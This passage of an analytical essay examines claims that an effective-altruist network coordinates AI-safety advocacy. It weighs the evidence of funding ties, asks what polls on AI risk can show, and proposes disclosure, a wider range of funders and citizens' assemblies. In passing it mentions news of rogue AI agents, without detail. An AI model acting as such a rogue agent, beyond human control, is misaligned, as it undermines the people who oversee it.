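The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, at first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he points to the $2.6 billion that donors have given to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which estimates that the money will save more than 340,000 lives. These donations show that the movement does more than worry about AI, but funding malaria nets doesn't address the complaint about who influences AI policy.

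*The Economist* defended effective altruism in an editorial that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It called the portrayal of effective altruists as undemocratic, cultish fanatics too crude, and said critics were attacking the people because that was easier than answering their arguments. But it agreed that effective altruists reach some odd conclusions, and said they had probably sped up the AI race they feared by helping to start AI companies.

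### Checking the claimed links

For six of the claims, the table lists the ties separately from what critics inferred from them. The article in the last row, Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), is a partisan piece about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient funds.

| Claim | Evidence of a tie | What critics inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei is at the centre of the movement (the memo) | His sister is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and works at Anthropic | That Amodei helped to build the network |
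| The movement arranged "Pacing the Frontier" (The Stanford Review) | The letter's organisers credited two non-profits, Guidelight and Encode, and Encode has funders in the network | That the letter was part of a larger plan |
| The movement used the report on the Hugging Face attack (The Stanford Review) | Investigators at METR and Redwood Research have long-standing ties to the movement, and Coefficient funds Redwood | That the investigators were preparing the ground for a slowdown |
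| Anthropic's donations lie behind two bills (The Stanford Review) | Anthropic ranks high on the lists of donors to Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte | That the money influenced the bills |
| Coxon's resignation was a planned media campaign (The Stanford Review) | The *Wall Street Journal* reportedly published an interview 18 minutes before his post | That the wider network planned it |
| A donor paid for hostile coverage of Nvidia's chief executive (Freedom Bunker) | Tarbell announced $480,000 for a podcast, which gave five of its first 11 episodes to the story | That the funding explains the coverage |

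The evidence for coordination is strongest in Coxon's case. If the timing is accurate, he must have arranged the interview beforehand, and an Encode lawyer who shared his post within 15 minutes may have known that it was coming. People who resign to make a public warning often arrange press coverage in advance. Only messages or a shared plan would show that donors or several organisations were involved.

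The other inferences are weaker. OpenAI itself had turned to Redwood after the attack, which is enough to explain the investigation without a hidden sponsor. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, and lists like the one for Lieu and Obernolte normally count gifts from employees and company PACs. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, had also supported Obernolte. The podcast's story involved the head of one of the world's most valuable companies, and many journalists without a grant would have covered it.

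The Stanford Review also made mistakes. It described "Pacing the Frontier" as a call for the government to slow AI development, when the employees had asked for tools to make a slowdown possible. It said that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but he was one of several founders, and the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its public head. Some of its other evidence consists of forum accounts, past romantic relationships and former flatmates.

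The groups coordinate by sharing drafts and sometimes campaigning together, and a critic could fairly say that their opinions are less independent than they look. But the claim that somebody directs the whole network needs evidence of instructions, which a map of grants can't provide.

### What the polls can and can't show

Forlini cites a Politico poll from around the time of the attacks in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. She writes that negative feeling about AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign. In the November exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, which also suggests that the attacks hadn't reassured people.

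These polls can't show whether the attacks failed or backfired. The 63% figure is from a single poll, and measuring a change would require asking the same question before and after the attacks. Even then, other events could explain a change. The attacks came within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, and weeks after news of rogue AI agents, so concern might have risen either more or less without them.

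Opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans can also cancel out in a national average. If concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among an equal number of Republicans, the average wouldn't move, but a bill that needs votes from both parties would be harder to pass. People can also fear AI while disliking the movement that warned them about it. To measure the effect of the attacks, researchers could show them to a random half of a sample and then ask everyone about AI risk, effective altruism and particular bills. This experiment wouldn't measure the effect on Republican legislators, who may care more about the president's opinion than about their constituents'.

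### Disclosure and other remedies

The easiest remedy is disclosure. Each group could publish its funders, its submissions to government and the offices where its fellows work. This would also give opponents better material, and they have already used Tarbell's own grant announcement as evidence against it. But the same facts tend to do more damage when a reporter uncovers them, and publishing them lets fair-minded readers check whether an accusation goes beyond the evidence.

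Listing funders on a website may not be enough to alert readers to possible conflicts of interest. According to Freedom Bunker, Tarbell's newsletter Transformer promises to tell readers when it reports on one of its funders, and an article calling for the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive carried no such note because Nvidia isn't a funder. But the donor behind Transformer's main funder has invested in Anthropic, which readers might want to know when an article is about AI companies or export controls. A better rule would also require Transformer to disclose its funders' financial interests in the subject.

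A wider range of funders would make it harder for one donor to shape the field, or for opponents to trace every connection back to the same couple. This works only if the new donors make their own decisions instead of following Coefficient's advice. Money from Anthropic's staff and investors could make the problem worse, because it would strengthen the suspicion that AI safety serves one company.

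Having members from different parties also helps. A conservative who supports testing of AI models can answer the charge that it is a left-wing project, and may notice when a proposal would needlessly offend half of Congress. Curi and Caputo describe AI safety as a bipartisan concern, so such people exist. But recruiting one or two Republicans as spokespeople won't change much unless they also help decide which policies to ask for.

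A citizens' assembly could give the public a say, which none of these remedies does. It brings together people chosen at random to hear competing experts, discuss the choices and make recommendations. Ireland used one with 99 members before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on catastrophic risk could consider how much current taxpayers should spend on refuges, or how long a delay in AI products they would accept for a given gain in safety. Shulman and Thornley's approach needs answers to questions like these, and surveys give only rough ones because small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. In one study they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

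The organisers of an assembly have a lot of power because they choose the question and the experts. If the network paid for it and supplied the speakers, the legitimacy objection would apply to the assembly as well. A parliament or government would be a better sponsor, with opponents of the network helping to choose the witnesses. Some details about dangerous pathogens would have to stay secret, which limits what members could examine. An assembly that meets over many months would also be too slow for an emergency, so it is better suited to setting a budget for pandemic prevention than to deciding whether a company may release an AI model next week.
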